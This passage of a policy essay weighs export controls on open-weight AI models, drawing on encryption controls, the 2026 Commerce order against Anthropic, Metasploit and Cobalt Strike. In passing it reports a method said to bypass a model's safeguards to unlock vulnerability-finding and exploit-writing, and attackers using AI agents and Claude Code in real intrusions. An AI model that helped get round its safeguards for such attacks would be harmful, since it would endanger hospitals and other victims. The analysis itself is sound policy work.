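The controls failed against capable adversaries mainly because those adversaries could have obtained encryption anyway. The National Research Council pointed out that encryption methods are pure knowledge, which people can carry across a border in their heads. A competent programmer could rebuild RSA from a textbook, and in the 1990s protesters printed a working version on T-shirts. By contrast, even people who know how a developer trained a frontier model would need scarce chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to make another. A government therefore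 has a much better chance of limiting who can *produce* such a model than it had with encryption. Corgea's *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models*, which is generally sympathetic to the comparison, concedes that hosted models also differ from encryption, because their providers can cut off access.

Once model weights are published, controls on them would face the same difficulty as controls on PGP. A trillion weights stored at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied at almost no cost.

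Foreign availability therefore has to be tested separately for each model. If attackers can already download an equally capable Chinese model, an American company keeps little from them by withholding its own weights. Lawfare describes the leading Chinese models as at or near the frontier. AISI's tests of hacking ability put open models a few months behind hosted ones. The argument from foreign availability does not yet apply to a model well ahead of everything that can be downloaded. The encryption surveys also suggest that a list of foreign models is of little use until somebody has measured what the models can do and how many people can run them.

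Encryption software and open-weight models are more alike in the skill they require. PGP was awkward enough to put off most people, and encryption spread when companies built it into products that took no effort to use. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some expertise at first, but other people can package it for beginners. The experience of the 1990s suggests that restricting the release of weights would mostly hold back casual users, while well-funded states would still get the capabilities they wanted. Holding back casual users of encryption did more harm than good for everyone except the intelligence agencies, because the great majority of those users had something to protect. The casual users of a model that can attack computers include criminals who could not have managed an attack alone, and delaying them by a few months could be useful.

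Encryption and model weights differ most in who benefits from their release. Encryption mainly protects the person who holds it, and it works as a defence without further invention. A bank that installs it is safer at once, whatever criminals do with their own copies. A model can search other people's systems for weaknesses and write the code to break in, and its release protects those people only if someone also uses it to find and repair the same weaknesses. Ransomware is the use of encryption that most resembles this, and it has also done the most harm to outsiders.

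Encryption hid some of Aum Shinrikyo's records but did not help the cult make nerve gas. An AI model that solved such a group's laboratory problems would contribute directly to the killing, so the fact that encryption's harms have been tolerable for decades is weak evidence about that risk.

Supporters of open weights can still draw on the 1990s for support. A restriction in one country gave foreign competitors an opening, and vague licensing rules drove small companies away from security altogether. Officials who want to restrict models should have to show that the harm is real and that their rule would reduce it, as the Sixth Circuit required of the government in Junger's case. But supporters cannot fairly claim that controls on software never work, because the encryption controls kept strong encryption out of most people's hands for several years.

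Supporters of restriction can point to that delay, but they have to explain how they would use it. In the 1990s the government used the time to keep reading other people's messages, while the public remained exposed. A delay in releasing a model's weights is easier to defend if the developer meanwhile lets hospitals, banks and software makers use the model to repair their systems. Otherwise, a restriction would repeat the worst feature of the encryption controls, which left defenders with weaker tools than attackers could get elsewhere.

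## Export controls applied to AI models, 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department took over the licensing of civilian encryption exports at the end of 1996. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it added the weights of some AI models to the items under its export controls. The Trump administration never enforced that control and has since deleted it. But in June 2026 it used export law against two hosted models, and their maker took them offline worldwide.

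### The AI Diffusion Rule

In 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bureau used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

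Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany, could move weights to most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. For most other recipients, officials would refuse a licence by default. The rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a foreign hospital could send requests to a model whose weights it was not allowed to hold.

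The bureau said it controlled weights in particular because rivals can often copy or work out a model's design, but the design is useless without the weights, and training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. It also cited how easily safeguards can be removed and the risk that a single leak would be permanent.

The rule exempted published weights. At the time, the bureau knew of no open-weight model that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", citing small research groups working on safety and small companies that had built some of the best translation tools. People could also train a published model further, within limits, without bringing it under the rule.

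A second exemption covered any closed model less capable than the best open one. For example, an American company that trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations would need a licence to send the weights to India. It would no longer need one if a Chinese company later published an open model that did as well on standard benchmarks. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a better one was free.

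The rule took foreign availability into account, which the encryption controls of the early 1990s had handled badly. It also limited the control on each model to the time open developers needed to catch up. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability held for AI in general, a typical model would have stayed under control for about half a year. The bureau accepted a temporary effect because it wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread.

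Under the rule, the United States claimed authority over closed weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology. Published weights were exempt, so a foreign developer could escape that authority by publishing its weights, even though publication puts them permanently beyond control.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The stated objections, none of them specific to weights, were that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

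A year after the announcement, Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect but that the department had stopped enforcing it. On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally repealed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No company ever had to comply with the control on weights, so there is no record of whether it would have worked.

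### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

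According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

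According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had warned senior officials about such a method, which reportedly unlocked the model's ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write exploits.

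Anthropic thought this was exaggerated. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

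The legal basis was new in two respects. Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously tried to control weights, but never a model as such. The department had also held for years that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the department did count offering software for download abroad as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

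The department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said these partners operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

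The shutdown worked because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. If the company had published Fable 5's weights at launch, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the letter. An open-weight developer also could not have promised to report malicious activity, and Lutnick's power to reimpose the restrictions would have had little effect.

The case is good evidence that a government can stop the use of a hosted model within hours, but no evidence that it can do the same once a model's weights are published. It also shows the harm of using that power bluntly, since an order aimed at foreigners cut Americans off from both models and left the organisations that defend critical infrastructure without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

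### Kimi K3 and foreign availability

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, less than a month after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic. The department could not restrict Kimi K3 as it had restricted Fable 5, because the developer was Chinese, the weights were public, and nobody needed Moonshot's permission to run the model.

Proposals in Washington included sanctions against Moonshot and a ban on using its models. The Commerce Department could put the company on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The listing might make it harder for Moonshot to get chips for its next model, but would not make Kimi K3 any less available. It would also do little to deter other Chinese developers if they already expected to be cut off from American chips.

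A ban on use would apply to American businesses, and perhaps to the American sites that host the weights. It might be justified if the worry were hidden behaviour in the model or dependence on a Chinese supplier. As a defence against hacking, it has the fault that Amodei identified, since it would mostly restrict people who are not attackers. Criminals could get the weights from a site abroad.

A ban would also need legal authority. The president's emergency economic powers do not cover the import or export of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Whether model weights count as informational materials is an open question. Congress could avoid that question by passing a new law, as it later did for TikTok.

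The government's voluntary testing scheme may have offered no answer either. Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the version presented to industry on 4 August leaves out open models. If so, American companies with hosted models would face a delay of up to 30 days while open models faced none. The scheme would also leave out American developers about to publish weights, for whom a test before release matters most because they cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Officials might have excluded open models because foreign developers have little reason to volunteer.

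Kimi K3's release weakened the case for controlling American models of similar ability, because a company that withheld one after July 2026 would have kept very little from attackers. Withholding a considerably stronger model would still have kept something from them, at least for some months. AISI and CAISI had measured Kimi K3's hacking ability and found it clearly behind the best American models, whereas critics of the encryption rules had relied mostly on counts of foreign products.

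### China's draft list

China may have more influence than the United States over the supply of open models, because its companies make the best ones. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

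Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This appears to mean that a developer could need official permission to publish a new model covered by the list, even if permission is easy to get. The American rule of 2025 required no such permission. The effect would depend largely on which models the final list covers and how often officials refuse.

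Until the final list comes into force, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

If Beijing began to hold back its strongest models, the argument from foreign availability would be much weaker in Washington, because American officials could no longer assume that an equivalent Chinese model would appear within months. The draft could equally be a bargaining tool or a way to keep valuable technology at home, in which case China might refuse few open releases. Either way, a government can prevent the spread of weights only before they are published, which is when a licence requirement would apply, and only the developer's own government is well placed to impose one.

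### Whether publishing weights is speech

If the US government required a license to publish model weights, it would face a constitutional challenge. Chilson and Whitehair, among others, argue that the First Amendment protects publishing them. Their argument builds on the encryption cases, which left open whether the First Amendment protects compiled code. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, so it did not raise the issue.

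Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-wrote *Open-Access AI*, argued against a general right to distribute weights in a 2024 Lawfare article. Judges protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and people do not use weights that way. A reader can learn an encryption method from four pages of Bernstein's code, but nobody learns anything from a printout of a billion numbers, which exist to make a computer do something. On this view, a limit on distributing weights is a limit on a product's function, not on speech, even though the product is digital.

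Rejecting a general right does not rule out narrower ones. If officials banned a model because they disliked its answers about politics, they would be suppressing ideas, whatever the legal status of its weights.

One reply is that people do study weights. Researchers publish them so that others can check their claims and examine how a model works, and GPT-6 Astra's success in reading a small network suggests that weights may become easier to interpret. But such study accounts for a small minority of downloads, so it would support an exception for research better than a right to publish to everyone.

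A better reply is that people use the model to write, translate and look for information, so a licence for publishing weights restricts a means of expression, much like a licence for printing presses. The Supreme Court has protected such means before. In 1983 it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, although these express nothing themselves. In a 2011 case about pharmacy records, the Court also said that creating and spreading information is speech. A court that followed this reasoning could find that the First Amendment applies without deciding whether anybody can read weights.

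Even then the publisher might lose. In 2001 the Second Circuit considered DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. It held that computer code can be speech even though it makes a machine act. But it upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. The government had to show that the restriction served a substantial interest and did not limit much more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals would surely count as a substantial interest.

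Rozenshtein therefore seems correct that there is no general right, though the users' interest is strong enough that courts should examine any restriction closely. A rule would have a fair chance in court if it covered only models that testing had shown could carry out serious attacks, set a deadline for officials and allowed an appeal. A licensing scheme as open-ended as the one Bernstein fought, or a letter without reasons like the one Anthropic described, would be much easier to challenge.

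### What the 1990s predicted correctly

Export controls again affected people in the United States, because Anthropic could not quickly offer a separate American service. Software companies in the 1990s had similarly not wanted to make separate domestic versions. Uncertain rules and the reaction abroad were problems both times. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Weak American browsers had similarly given Brokat and Baltimore Technologies a market. An open-weight model is an obvious choice for a foreign customer who fears being cut off.

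Neither government has tried to recall weights that are already public, which the spread of PGP had shown to be futile.

Governments can control hosted models, despite the popular lesson that they cannot control software. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 the same day, which no official could have done with PGP. Governments can also control the development of frontier models through the chips it requires.

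Chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Customs officers can seize a shipment of chips, whereas model weights can cross a border in an encrypted transfer that looks like any other. Chip controls also apply before a model exists, so they do not depend on keeping a file secret.

Chinese companies can still get around limits on chip exports. The Diffusion Rule cited reports that some had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Others could rent computing power in a third country, which the Commerce Department had said since 2009 was not an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule of November 2026 is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if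 they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that they will end up elsewhere.

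The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers have still published models only months behind American ones. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure how much difference they made, and the same is true of the encryption controls. Chips are easier to control than weights, but the evidence so far does not show that restricting chips keeps capable open models out of circulation for long.

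Chip controls also do nothing about models that are already public, which take far less hardware to run than to train. They don't affect an American company that publishes its weights either, because it can buy chips freely. Since the repeal of November 2026, the Commerce Department has had no standing control on weights that it could extend to such a release. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could write a new one by defining the technical features it is concerned about. Otherwise it would have to rely on company-specific letters like the one it sent to Anthropic, and an open-weight developer would have to receive its letter before uploading the weights.

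## Metasploit and freely published attack tools

The signatories of the July 2026 letter argued that defenders need AI models as capable as the ones attackers use. Security professionals have argued much the same about hacking tools for more than twenty years. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Testers need working exploits, and since 2003 many have got them from Metasploit, a free exploit framework that anyone can download, including criminals and spies.

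Metasploit is a closer precedent for a model that can hack than a compiler or an encryption program is, because it is designed to break into computers. It is also old enough that researchers have studied who uses such tools and whether published attack code leads to more attacks.

### How a module reduces the skill needed

An exploit on its own is often hard to use. If a researcher publishes code that exploits a memory error in a mail server, the code may work only against the version on the researcher's own machine. A tester who faces a slightly different version has to work out what to change, which requires a test machine and a good understanding of the flaw. HD Moore, who created Metasploit, found problems like this in almost all public exploit code. Moore recalls in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that the code often lacked basic information about the flaw's constraints, which made a typical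 example useless for professional work.

Metasploit puts each exploit into a module with a standard format. The module's author handles differences between versions and records any limits the exploit has to respect. The code that gains access is separate from the payload, the code that runs afterwards, for example to give the user control of the machine. The user picks a module, a target and a payload, and the framework combines them. An improvement to one payload therefore benefits many exploits. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, allowing at most 513 combinations.

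Only one person has to understand the flaw. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a module widens the Goldilocks zone from people who can repair a broken exploit to include people who can only follow a menu. Moore wanted this for defenders, and told Dark Reading in *HD Moore Unplugged* that administrators should not need to be exploit experts to decide whether to install a patch. Attackers benefit from the same convenience, though they still have to find a vulnerable target and know what to do once inside.

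### Why Moore gave it away

In 2003 Moore was a tester at a small security firm that relied on scripts and public tools. The managers said there was no time to build anything better, so he built Metasploit for fun, at first as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were the weapons. He released version 1.0 that October with 11 exploits. Most people ignored it or told him it was a terrible idea. Critics of version 2.0 called it a tool for "script kiddies", an insult for unskilled people who run other people's attack code. In *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), from the security company Rapid7, Moore recalled that many people had thought Metasploit should not be legal to use. Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the code free.

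Moore has given several reasons for publishing. He told Roberts, in *The mind of HD Moore*, that by 2003 many researchers who used to publish had taken jobs or moved on, while private companies had started to hoard security information. In Assured's *Five Minutes With* (2025), he said that only rich companies could afford testing tools, and that software makers wanted to make publishing exploits a crime. On The Decibel Podcast, he said that wide publication was the only way to make software makers take security seriously.

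Supporters of free attack tools usually argue that defenders need what attackers use and that attackers will have it regardless. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, quote a version of the second claim, that restrictions mainly hurt law-abiding users because criminals can buy equivalent tools on black markets. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, summarises the opponents' reply that free tools spare attackers the cost of developing their own. Both sides may be right about different attackers, since a well-funded group loses little if it has to pay for tools, while a poor one may have to settle for something worse.

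Moore's own history weakens the claim that attackers already had everything in Metasploit. If most public exploits were useless to professional testers until his team rewrote them, they were probably not much use to ordinary criminals either, and Metasploit gave both groups usable exploits they had lacked.

### Who uses the free tools

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, tried to bring data to the debate. When a malware author copies a published library (a package of reusable code), the compiled program contains recognisable sequences of machine code. Litvak and colleagues compiled public attack libraries with many different settings to find the sequences each could produce. They then searched for those sequences in a database of millions of malware samples, according to Virus Bulletin's *The OST map*.

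The Daily Swig (2020) described a study that checked 80 projects against thousands of samples already attributed to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports. Information Security Buzz's *Expert On Malware Gangs Love Open Source Offensive Hacking Tools* (2020) gives a total of 129 tools, 20 more than the sum of those figures.

Attackers had most often adopted memory-injection libraries and remote access tools. Memory-injection libraries load code straight into a computer's memory, where antivirus software may have more trouble finding it than on the disk. Remote access tools let an attacker control a computer from a distance. Neither kind of tool depends on one particular flaw, so no single patch makes it useless.

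Litvak sorted the users into three skill levels. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that revealed where it came from. A middle group, mostly criminals, could adapt the tools. The most skilled, often working for governments, built them into their own systems. Criminals had a strong motive to use free tools because they had less money than government groups.

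Turla, a spying group widely linked to Russia, had used Metasploit for two years as a first step into its targets' computers. Turla could have written its own tool, but with Metasploit, a failed attack would leave only traces of a tool that anyone might have used. Withholding Metasploit would have deprived Turla of this disguise, but probably not of the ability to break in.

The map shows who used the tools, but not what those attackers would have done without them. A criminal group might have bought a similar tool, written a worse one or given up, and there is no way to tell which from the copied code in its malware. The method also misses code that attackers have rewritten heavily. Litvak told The Daily Swig that there was still no hard data on the benefits of publishing, and doubted that remote access tools and similar packages did much good.

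Other records confirm that misuse is common. *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), a page in the American non-profit MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, lists dozens of groups and campaigns that used tools made by others, many of them free. More than thirty entries name Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, and only four name Metasploit. The list is incomplete, since its entry for Turla omits the group's use of Metasploit. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers that sent instructions to malware. Metasploit was one of the two tools most often used to run them, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

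### Whether published exploits lead to attacks

Other researchers start with the flaws and ask whether attackers are more likely to use those with published exploit code. Most publicly known flaws have a number on a common list called CVE, so researchers can compare the list with collections of exploit code and records from network sensors.

Few software flaws get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164. About 4.1 per cent had one within a year. Where an exploit appeared, the median delay was two days. Some types of flaw were much more likely than others to have one. These figures measure the publication of exploits, not attacks, but they show that exploit writers are selective about which flaws they work on.

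In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 and checked which ones attackers had used within twelve months. Attackers had used 3.7 per cent of all the flaws, 16.5 per cent of those with published exploit code, and 37.1 per cent of the 283 with an exploit in Metasploit or one of two similar frameworks.

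They also built a formula that estimates the probability of attack from 16 features, including the software's maker and the type of flaw. With the other features held constant, published code multiplied the odds of an attack by about 4.5, and inclusion in a framework multiplied them by a further 7.4. In their worked example, the formula gave BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's remote desktop software, a 95 per cent chance of attack within a year. With the other features unchanged, the estimate would have been 73 per cent without the framework exploit and 37 per cent without any public exploit code.

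Publishing the code did not necessarily raise the risk from 37 to 95 per cent, because the same flaws tend to attract both researchers and criminals. If a flaw gives control of millions of Windows machines over the internet, researchers write exploits for it because the result will be useful or make them famous, and criminals attack it because there are so many victims. Hardly anyone in either group bothers with a flaw in an obscure photo program. Published exploits and attacks would therefore be correlated even if criminals never read the published code. The formula accounts for some of a flaw's attractiveness by including the software's maker and the type of flaw, but it omits how many machines run the program and how easy the flaw is to exploit.

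Researchers could remove this selection problem by publishing exploits for a random half of a set of flaws and withholding the rest, but nobody is likely to try this. The next best approach is to follow the same flaws over time. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* reported that detected attacks rose five-fold when exploit code came out. This is better evidence of cause, since the flaw itself is no more attractive to attackers the day after publication than the day before. But many sensors can detect an attack only after somebody has written a signature, a pattern that identifies it, and published code makes signatures easier to write. Some of the rise may therefore come from better detection.

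The most direct attempt to settle the dispute is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the research firm Cyentia did the analysis. The report used records of about six billion instances of flaws on 13 million devices at nearly 500 organisations, together with attack data from the security company Fortinet and other sources. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the others and affected six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an outsider run code on the target, those with published exploit code had almost 30 times as much activity.

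The analysts also found that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when an exploit was published before the patch rather than after it. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, averaging 63 days against 53 for the others, and detection signatures appeared more slowly. The analysts concluded that publishing exploits before patches, and perhaps publishing them at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

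The conclusion about early publication is fairly convincing, because the analysts looked for the benefits that supporters had claimed and didn't find them. But some exploits may have become public before a patch because criminals were already using them in attacks. The broader conclusion is weaker. The 15-fold figure has the same selection problem as the EPSS results, and the study measured help to defenders only by the speed of repair and detection, without counting the break-ins that companies avoided because a tester had found the weakness first.

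### What defenders get from published tools

An ordinary security scan can find signs of a flaw in a server, but a tester with an exploit can show that somebody could get in, which is harder for a manager to ignore. Free tools make such tests affordable for small firms and give students something to learn on, though nobody has counted how many attacks this prevents.

Defenders also use public tools to recognise malware. Litvak wrote detection rules based on the tools' compiled code, which attackers find harder to disguise than the text inside a program. In June 2020 Intezer searched for one of the memory-injection libraries and found many tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that almost no antivirus product had detected. The rules work only on attackers who copied public code, so this benefit partly makes up for a problem that publication helped to create.

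Published attack tools also help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, a benefit that is easier to measure. Most organisations cannot keep up with new flaws. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8* found that the median organisation fixes about 15 per cent of its open flaws each month, and that starting with those that have public exploit code works 11 times better than going by the standard severity score. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) tested similarly simple rules on attacks from December 2022. Sensors recorded attacks that month on 60.5 per cent of the flaws in Metasploit, compared with 53.2 per cent of those on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. The Metasploit flaws also made up a larger share of all the flaws attacked, 14.9 per cent against 5.9 per cent.

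Metasploit's list is therefore a good guide to what attackers will try, though this could be partly because they use Metasploit. The sensors also record failed attempts and cannot distinguish criminals from researchers. Jacobs and his co-authors doubted that researchers accounted for much of the activity, but they had no reliable way to check.

Mario Silic's *Dual-use open source security software in organizations* (2013) studied whether such tools increase or reduce risk, a question academics had largely neglected. According to the summary Happe and Cito quote, the practitioners Silic surveyed saw both benefits and harms. For *Information Security and Open Source Dual Use Security Software* (2013), Silic and Back interviewed hackers and security professionals. They found that the professionals generally trusted free security tools but large organisations tended to avoid them. Both studies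 report opinions, many of them from people who used the tools at work.

No study has measured the net effect of publishing attack tools. The evidence that published exploits increase attacks is fairly good, despite the selection problem. The evidence of benefit consists mostly of examples, opinions and the use of published exploits to choose which patches to apply. This imbalance does not prove that publication does more harm than good, because sensors cannot record the attacks that testing prevented.

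### Frameworks that use AI models

A Metasploit user must decide which module to try and what to do next. Newer frameworks leave much of this decision-making to a language model. HexStrike AI, which appeared in 2025 as a tool for authorised testing, connects AI agents to more than 150 existing security tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* describes how the tool turns a vague instruction into a precise sequence of steps suited to the target.

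Criminals took an interest in HexStrike AI almost immediately. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Weaponize HexStrike AI* (2025), citing a report by the security company Check Point, said that people on criminal forums claimed to have used it against three flaws that the software company Citrix had disclosed the week before. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) also relies on forum discussions. These are good evidence of interest but poor evidence of successful attacks, because criminals who sell access have reason to boast.

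Later evidence was stronger. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several criminal operations that had relied for weeks on Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted programming agent. MITRE's list includes two campaigns in which attackers combined AI with free security tools: a spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 and a breach of Mexican government systems. Several of the best-documented cases therefore involve hosted models, whose providers can see and report abuse. The NCSC's notice of November 2026 also mentioned open models.

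Researchers have mostly followed the custom of publishing. Happe and Cito reviewed 15 experimental systems that use language models to attack computers. The developers of 13 discussed ethics, and two-thirds released code or other materials. The most common justification was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. One team argued that its system could do little harm because it had only five exploits, though it had at least partly succeeded in attacking nine of ten simulated networks and had fully succeeded on five.

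Happe and Cito think researchers can release these systems as they release other general attack tools, and can address the greater autonomy with precautions such as human approval of risky steps. They are hardly neutral, as they wrote three of the papers in their own review. But an attacker who downloads the code can delete the approval step. A stronger argument for release is that the software connecting a model to existing tools is fairly easy to write, so withholding it would not delay a competent programmer for long. Such a system depends much more on the model than on this software, and few people could build the model themselves.

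### Where modules and models differ

Metasploit helped less skilled attackers most, because skilled attackers would have had exploits without it. An open-weight model would probably also help less skilled attackers most, unless it is well ahead of anything attackers can already use.

A model also replaces more skill than a module does. Metasploit provides the means to break in, but the user still has to plan the attack, whereas the agent in CrowdStrike's Argentine case needed little more than a target. Writing a module for a new flaw takes an expert, which has limited the number of modules. Householder and colleagues found that only about one flaw in 25 had a public exploit within a year. Many of the others were not worth attacking, but some may have been safe because nobody had bothered to write an exploit. GLM-5.3's cheap attack on Firefox suggests that this protection is weakening.

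A Metasploit module usually attacks a known flaw, and once a patch exists, everyone who installs it is safe from that module. How quickly this happens depends on the software. Kenna Security found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP, a maker of business software. Attackers can use an AI model to look for flaws that nobody has reported. Defenders can do the same, but each flaw they find still needs its own patch, and users of slowly updated software will wait longest. Remote access tools are in some ways a better comparison with models than exploits are, because defenders cannot stop the misuse of either tools or models with a patch and have to detect each use.

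Nobody can recall a Metasploit module or a set of model weights once it is published. But a module loses most of its value over time, as people update their machines to fix the flaw it exploits. Old weights also become less useful against well-defended targets, but attackers can still use them to find flaws in new software.

In the worst cases, groups such as Wizard Spider, whose ransomware has shut down hospital computers, have used Metasploit as one of several tools. That harm is serious, yet the framework is still legal and free. But Metasploit can only attack computers. A general model can also help a fraudster write to victims or, if it is capable enough, help someone make a pathogen. Metasploit's history provides no evidence about either of these risks.

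## Cobalt Strike: a restricted tool that leaked and was partly contained

The makers of Cobalt Strike tried to keep it from criminals, which Metasploit's makers never did because their tool was free from the start. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulating attacks, first sold in 2012 and now owned by the security company Fortra. Penetration testers use it once they are inside a network, to find out how far a real intruder could get. Fortra vets customers before selling them a licence, which costs several thousand dollars a year.

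Criminals got Cobalt Strike despite the restrictions. They cracked old versions, altering them to run without a valid licence, and the source code also leaked. Britain's National Crime Agency says that pirated copies became the "go-to" tool for intruders from the mid-2010s. The legal version came with free training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the tool.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Attackers used such copies against Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica. Groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies.

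A developer whose closed weights were stolen would be in a position similar to Fortra's. Despite choosing its users carefully, it would have lost control of a copy, which it would then have to find and disable.

### How investigators find the servers

An attacker who uses Cobalt Strike puts a small program called Beacon on the victim's computer. Beacon contacts a command-and-control server, which the attacker uses to direct compromised computers. Beacon checks for instructions, carries them out, sends back the results and waits before checking again. The victim's computer starts each exchange, so the traffic can look like ordinary web browsing and pass through a firewall that blocks incoming connections.

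Infected computers must be able to reach the Cobalt Strike server that controls them, so investigators usually can too. An unmodified server used a default security certificate and answered simple probes in a recognisable way. Security companies scan the internet for these signs and can sometimes find a server before anyone has used it in an attack.

Recorded Future's *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) counted 1,441 Cobalt Strike servers in 2020 and 3,691 in 2021. Some of the increase came from better detection, but scanning still missed many servers. The security company BlackBerry, which also analysed Beacon programs, found about 6,000 in 2021. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) reported a 65 per cent rise in 2024.

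Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) puts Cobalt Strike's share of the servers linked to attack tools at more than half in 2025, the latest full year, down from about two-thirds. It doesn't give a total, but the number of Cobalt Strike servers had fallen slightly. There were probably still far more than in 2020, but the company adds new detection methods every year, so nobody can tell how much of the growth was real.

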